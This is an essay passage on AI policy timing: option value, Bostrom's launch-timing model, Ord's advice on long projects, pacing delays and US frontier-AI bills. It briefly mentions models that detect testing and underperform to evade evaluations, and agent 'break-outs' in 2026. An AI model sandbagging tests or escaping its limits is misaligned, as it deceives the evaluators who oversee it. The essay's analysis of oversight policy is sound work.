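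In an interview that Tom Reed wrote up, Irving says he thinks superintelligence could come within two or three years, but that it could also take 10 to 20. He says the AI companies' plans for aligning it might work, but all the evidence for them comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects. Yudkowsky and Soares see a strong chance that nobody will know when worrisome AI is coming until governments can no longer do anything about it (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It).

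If Irving is right, the chance that the evidence will come too late is close to 100%, so there is nothing to gain by waiting and people should act on the odds they have. In the example, that means taking the precaution if the danger has more than a 1% chance of being real. But a worldwide pause would cost far more than 10. If it cost 300 on the same scale, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 30%. Irving's estimate of 50% is above that threshold, while most of the forecasts of extinction from AI in the surveys and tournaments are far below it. His conclusion therefore depends as much on that estimate as on the claim that evidence will come too late, and open disputes alone can't justify 50% rather than 5%.

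If only smarter-than-human AI can settle the disputes, they will still be open when a pause ends. The pause would have to help in some other way, for example by giving researchers time to build safeguards that work whichever side is right.

People who expect gradual progress, such as Barnett and colleagues, think early, limited failures will provide the evidence in time. The break-outs of 2026 give this view some support, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed within months to give outside evaluators more access.

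Gradual progress gives more useful warning to people who can respond quickly. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* notes that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and that California passed SB 53, a fairly light AI transparency law, in September 2025. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 131 days, the length of task AI can complete would grow about 240-fold over a period that long. If legislators needed that much time again, they would have to start acting when AI could handle tasks only 1/240 as long as the dangerous ones. A company can cut off its agents' internet access in a day, so the same steady trend could give it plenty of warning while giving a legislature almost none.

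### Policies that produce evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on limited evidence may lead governments to impose ineffective or unnecessary measures. But if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

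*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should base AI policy on evidence and use policy to produce more of it. It recommends that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but warns against demanding too much of it before regulating. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. If governments won't regulate without evidence, and companies won't disclose evidence unless regulation makes them, the evidence may never appear. The paper therefore argues that the first rules should make AI risks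 easier to study. Its 15 proposed goals include registering models, assessing risks independently, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It found that seven major jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU, could all do considerably more to pursue these goals.

Both groups want laws that generate evidence, so they agree more than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly over how much proof a government needs before it goes further. Casper and colleagues are right that waiting won't necessarily produce this evidence, because the companies hold most of it and can keep it secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

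The worked example shows what such rules could be worth. If the information has a 30% chance of coming too late, waiting costs about 15 on average, so acting now for 10 is better. Suppose that spending 1 on inspections and incident reports would cut that chance to 10%. Waiting would then cost about 6.5, including the inspections and reports, and would be the best of the three choices. But if they cut the chance only to 25%, waiting would cost almost 14, and acting now would be better.

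### Amodei and "transparency first"

Dario Amodei argued for laws of this kind in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", which would require every leading AI company to disclose its safety practices. Lawmakers would learn from the disclosures which dangers were real, and could then write stricter rules. Amodei worried that detailed rules written too early might turn into "safety theater".

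Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objected that this plan didn't fit Amodei's own forecast that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. Light rules on transparency had taken almost three years, so Hashim saw no reason to expect binding ones in less than one. He also thought Amodei kept switching between defending the plan as wise, given how little anyone knew, and defending it as all Congress would accept. But if politics was the only obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for stronger laws.

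By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so his company, Anthropic, supported measures that kept later choices open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He changed his mind mainly because of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that leading models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through hacking.

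Amodei now proposed rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly. He expects that stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, but doesn't want them yet.

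Amodei can fairly say that he followed the logic of option value by waiting, learning something and acting on it. But in the June essay he worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind AI's progress, which largely concedes Hashim's point. Learning about a danger early is useless if passing a law then takes too long. The worked example counts information as on time only if people still have time to put the precaution in place after receiving it.

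### Known and unknown thresholds

Even people who agree about a danger may fail to act together if they don't know where it begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten students in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Each player could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and announce what they planned to give, but the announcements weren't binding.

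When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, groups usually reached it. They did about as well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and groups almost always suffered the loss.

The payoffs explain why. If everyone gives 15 chips and the threshold is exactly 150, a player who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. A player who gives a €1 chip then gains 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from the pool, for a net loss of 80 cents. Each player therefore does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though each chip is worth about €2 to the ten players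 together.

In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided the loss when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, and the shift between the two was fairly sharp. Better evidence about a threshold might therefore change nothing for a long time and then quite suddenly make cooperation possible. AI companies differ from the students in the experiment because a few companies matter far more than the rest and each hopes to gain by being first. But they face a similar temptation, because no company can tell whether its next model will be the one that crosses the threshold.

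### Commitments that depend on test results

Rivals can agree on an artificial threshold if they can't locate the real one. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes promises by developers to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to be able to prevent both that kind of misuse and theft of the model.

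Such a commitment suits people who disagree about timelines. A sceptic who thinks the ability is 20 years away gives up almost nothing by agreeing, and someone who expects it next year gets a precaution that is ready when it arrives. The commitment also makes the response faster, because people have already argued about what to do.

The test has to detect the ability early enough to leave time to prepare safeguards. If preparation takes six months and the length of task AI can complete doubles every 131 days, the commitment must take effect when AI can complete tasks about 38% as long as the dangerous ones. The test also has to produce a clear result, and current tests often don't. For example, a commitment tied to a 100-hour time horizon would have been unenforceable with the tasks METR was using in May, which couldn't reliably measure horizons that long. Models that can detect testing could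 also perform below their ability, so the test would miss it.

An artificial threshold also lacks the laboratory game's automatic penalty. A company that ignores its own threshold may gain a lead over its rivals, and will lose money only if customers, courts or governments punish it. Companies are therefore most likely to break voluntary commitments when keeping them is expensive.

### Counting the cost of delay

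In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. He likens developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because it might cure most of what now kills people, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would then lengthen the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone were above 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

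Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk each year. These are some of the results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
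| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The model weighs the lives that another year of research would save against the people who would die during that year. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year's research raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, a gain of 2.5%. The model also assumes that 2.5% of people, one in 40, die each year, so a long wait isn't worthwhile. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

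(m₀ − m₁) / (λ + m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch and λ (lambda) is the rate at which the risk falls. With a 10% yearly fall in risk, that is about 19%. The model therefore recommends launching superintelligence when it still has almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

This result depends heavily on the death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right life expectancy of 40 years, but it places too many deaths in the early years. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, a share that will rise as the people now alive grow older. With a rate of 1%, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk is about 8%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to more than eight years. Valuing distant years of life less also lengthens some waits. At a discount rate of 3%, Bostrom's eight-month wait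 becomes 2.6 years.

The other main objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Olle Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* classes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse a perspective that excludes future people. He added that governments take an even narrower one, since they care little about people in other countries. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify ignoring future generations. Counting them would make far longer waits worthwhile.

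Bostrom's most useful suggestion is to time a pause for just after AGI becomes possible, when he expects safety research to progress fastest because researchers can finally study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that stage for a few months or years before using AGI widely. He also replaces the fixed date with a rule that depends on test results. In one version, the decision-maker initially considers the risk equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system with a 20% risk fails one test in five. If nothing else changed, passing one test would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and passing three would lower it to about 9%. Such tests quickly expose a terrible system but are much worse at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

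He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. An unused pause therefore has option value, and someone who expects to get only one might save it for the arrival of AGI. But Kokotajlo's point of no return could pass before then, if society already depended too heavily on AI, or distrusted its own institutions too much, to agree on a pause.

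## What should be done now if the date is unknown?

People who don't know when transformative AI will arrive still have to choose careers, fund research and write laws. The value of a plan is its average value over all the dates on which AI might arrive, weighted by the probability of each date. People who plan for a single year, usually the median of a trusted forecast, can misjudge that value. Suppose the median is eight years away, with a 47% chance that AI arrives within seven years and a 53% chance that it arrives within nine. A seven-year project then has a 53% chance of finishing in time and a nine-year project has a 47% chance, so they are nearly equally good bets. Someone who plans only for the median will count the seven-year project at full value and reject the nine-year project as useless.

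In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord applies this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A five-year project is therefore better than one that has its effect immediately if, ignoring that chance, it would achieve more than 1.25 times as much (1/0.8).

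| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value a five-year project keeps | How many times better it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 38% | 62% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

The 38% row is for someone who started with Ord's forecast and raised it because of METR's findings at Anthropic. That person has little reason to abandon a good long project, but someone at 70% often has reason to.

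The table slightly understates the value of long projects because it assumes that the alternatives pay off immediately, and few do. If the forecaster at 70% also sees a 20% chance that AI arrives within a year, a one-year project keeps 80% of its value, and the five-year project needs to be only 2.7 times as good to match it. Many long projects also do some good before they finish. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years would still prefer it about half the time after allowing for AI, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

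### Reasons to favour early or late dates

Effort can do more good in some scenarios than in others, so people shouldn't divide it among possible dates strictly by probability. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for favouring early dates in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Each extra worker adds less as a field fills up, and he expected many more people to work on AI risk in the future. Those people can help if AI comes late, but only the people already working on the risk can help if it comes early.

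Suppose AI has a 30% chance of coming early, when 1,000 people will have worked on the problem, and a 70% chance of coming late, when 10,000 will have. If an extra worker's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of workers, someone who prepares for the early date can expect to do about 4.3 times as much good as someone who prepares for the late one (0.3/1,000 against 0.7/10,000). The advantage shrinks as more people make the same choice. Ord thinks governments and universities do far too little to prepare for early AI, but that specialists in AI risk may already focus on it too much.

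Work that compounds is more valuable if the date is late. A research field that starts with 10 people and grows by 40% a year has 54 after five years and 289 after ten. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe a decade ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Hundreds of people now work in that field. In an earlier paper, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that early work should set a field's direction, train its members and help it grow, and that more of the work on specific dangers should wait until people can see those dangers clearly.

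However, some slow work can't wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate research. A company or country that already had a commanding lead would have much less reason to sign.

Plans for late dates also have to allow for a different world. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models. By 2035, other companies may lead the industry, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. People who prepare for that world should depend less on today's officials and executives and be more open to ideas that would fail now.

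### Hedging and dividing the work

Hedging means putting more effort into a scenario than its probability alone justifies, because people would be badly unprepared for it. A government that sees a 20% chance of AI arriving within five years might spend 35% of its preparation budget on measures that would be ready by then. Spending 95% would be betting on an early date.

Ord wants somebody to prepare for each plausible period, while most people specialise in what suits them instead of preparing for every period themselves. For example, a civil servant who might run a ministry in ten years and an engineer who is good at testing models each gain little by taking up the other's work.

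Ord also warns against choosing a plan to minimise regret. Suppose a short project is worth 10 no matter when AI arrives. A long project is worth 18 if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that it won't finish in time. The long project is worth more on average, at 14.4. But someone who chooses it could end up 10 worse off than with the short one, while someone who chooses the short project could miss out on only 8. Someone who wants to minimise their largest possible regret will therefore choose the short project, even though it does less good on average. Ord says that people may feel foolish when AI overtakes their work, but this doesn't mean they chose badly.

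This answer is right for one person but incomplete for a group. If a hundred people all choose long projects and AI arrives early, all hundred projects fail. The first few short projects are probably worth much more than the hundredth, so a group should divide its members between short and long projects, even if each member would choose a long one alone.

### How much time the 2026 pacing plan would buy

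Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI improves. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Amodei's September plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of development, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Franzen notes that the first step did not slow any of Anthropic's training runs.

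Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

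*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Measure | What it postpones | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
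| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
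| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, so the later run can start with better methods. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Even then, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the model behind these estimates slightly understates the effect of the training delay. The estimates are all very uncertain, and they come from a group that recently concluded its August model was wrong.

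If they are roughly right, the plan gains far less time than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 7% and each additional year of safety work would halve it. A delay of two and a half days would reduce the risk to 6.97%, a delay of 126 days to 5.5%, and a delay of a year to 3.5%.

Counting the days of progress postponed misses part of the training delay's value, since six weeks of security work could prevent a theft. But the count also suggests that Anthropic gave up less than Amodei implies when he calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the delay postpones its progress by only a few days, the company can't lose much of its research lead, though it may lose some sales. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training.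 Another replied that such a public claim would invite whistleblowers if it were false.

Others want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei offers to slow to 85 when the driver should stop. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

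Amodei believes a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism with hardly any argument.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post offered a better defence of Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points. But every company can believe this about itself. Three companies that reason this way will all keep going, even if each thinks stopping together would raise the chance to 95%. The defence is therefore a good argument for binding rules on all of them.

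### How long laws take

Governments struggle to act quickly even when they want to. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. US regulators held a key meeting on its emergency approval almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

Laws also take time to implement after they pass. More than a year after California passed SB 53, its AI transparency law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the choices the state still faced in implementing it.

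*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI now before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main approach |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
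| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet government standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties and the only one that deals directly with pacing. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December.

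Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. At METR's faster rate, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 18-fold during those 18 months. Someone with Ord's forecast would still expect the measures to start in time, but Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before December 2028.

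The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency. This is a sensible hedge against AI arriving early, but the tests meant to show when to use that power would come much later. Outside evaluators could help in the meantime. Anthropic's began work within three months of the company's September promise, and Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

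Work on methods for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits can begin before Congress passes any legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal AI regulation and found that the blueprint's evaluations and audits depend on methods that nobody has developed yet.

### Choosing measures that work in many scenarios

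Robust decision-making is a method for choosing policies when people can't agree on probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners have since used it for problems such as water supply in the American West. It works roughly like this:

1. List the possible policies and the uncertainties that could affect them.
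2. Create many scenarios, often thousands, by varying those uncertainties.
3. Estimate how each policy performs in each scenario.
4. Find out what the scenarios in which a policy fails have in common.
5. Change the policy to prevent those failures, and test it again.

The planners then prefer a policy that works acceptably in most scenarios to one that works very well in a few and very badly in the rest. Unlike planners who use maximin, they don't judge a policy only by its worst case.

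A rough analysis with three scenarios is enough to compare four measures, though a full one would use a computer model. In the table, "early" means within three years, "late" means after more than ten years, and the ratings are judgments.

| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Value if AI comes early | Value if late | Value if never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models | Low | Months if voluntary, years if law requires it | Moderate, since methods are immature | High, if methods improve | Some, by finding ordinary faults |
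| Incident reporting | Very low | None where states already require it | Moderate, since the record is short | High, because it shows trends | Some, for ordinary safety |
| Six-week training delay | Low to moderate | Weeks | Small, mostly from better security | Very small, mostly as practice | Small loss |
| Worldwide moratorium | Very high | Probably years | Very high if ready, but it probably won't be | High, if researchers use the time well | Large loss |

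Outside evaluation and incident reporting work tolerably well in every scenario. Reporting is further along, because three state frameworks already include it, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. But these frameworks cap a company's total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $3 million on computing in about 40 minutes. The federal draft that IAPP discusses would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would be more likely to matter to a company.

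The moratorium fails if AI comes before governments are ready to enforce it, and it gives up a lot for no benefit if AI never becomes dangerous. Following the last step of robust decision-making, governments could reduce both problems by preparing for a moratorium without starting one. They could develop ways to inspect data centres and track chips, and agree on what would trigger a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for something close to this. Preparing would give up little compared with a moratorium, and would cut the time needed to start one from years to perhaps months.

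Work on verifying AI treaties might also produce better ideas. Ord recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were destroying bombers, they sawed the aircraft in half and left the pieces where the other side could see them. He thinks many people who say that nobody could verify an AI treaty have spent less than a day on the problem.

A weakness of robust decision-making is that it can favour mild measures, which rarely do badly, even when none of them is strong enough to prevent a disaster. A 14-day wait is harmless in nearly every scenario, but Häggström may be right that it is hopelessly inadequate in the worst ones. Which measures pass depends on what "tolerably" means. Evaluation and reporting pass easily if a measure only has to impose little burden, but both might fail when AI comes early if the chance of catastrophe must stay below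 1%. Planners would then have to consider much stronger measures.

### Objections to acting early

Much of the effort people put into preparing for early AI will be wasted if it comes late. Rules written for today's models may be useless for the systems of 2035. Someone who abandons a good project due to finish in 2029 for a worse one due next year also loses value if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Some waste is unavoidable, just as most people who insure their homes never have a fire. But people can limit it by choosing measures that are also useful for other purposes, and by writing laws that let regulators revise technical standards without returning to the legislature.

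Early rules could also protect the companies that already dominate the industry from competition. If evaluations cost each developer $20 million a year, they would take a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget but equal only 0.05% of what Anthropic now spends on computing. Lawmakers can exempt developers who use less than a set amount of computing power. They would have to review the limit often, since small developers' models will eventually match the dangerous abilities of today's largest models.

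Powerful companies may prefer weak rules to expensive ones. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He thinks it would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and might forestall stronger laws later. This is a reason to watch who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that governments should wait. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. Incumbents would have less influence over binding standards than over voluntary ones, though they would still lobby.

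The most difficult objection is that people who demand drastic action too soon will lose credibility. Suppose campaigners could ask for a moratorium now, with a 10% chance of success, or wait and have a 40% chance of getting one later. If they ask now and fail, the later chance drops to 20%. If AI comes early, asking now gives a 10% chance of having a moratorium in time, and waiting gives none. If AI comes late, asking now gives a 28% chance across both attempts, and waiting gives 40%. Asking now is better only if the chance that AI comes early is above about 55%.

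With these numbers, someone who shares Ord's forecast should wait, and someone who shares Christiano's might not. But a failed request can also make the idea familiar, so that a later request is more likely to succeed. If failure raised the later request's chance of success from 40% to 45%, campaigners should ask now, whatever date they expect. The politics of 2026 gives this some support. After a summer of incidents and increasingly urgent warnings, all three federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

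Campaigners can protect their credibility by giving a range of dates. A politician who says transformative AI will arrive in 2027 will look foolish if it doesn't, but one who says there is a one-in-five chance of it within five years won't. Campaigners can also begin with requests that don't depend on a date. A law that makes companies report break-outs by their AI agents would be easy to defend in 2035 even if nothing terrible had happened by then.
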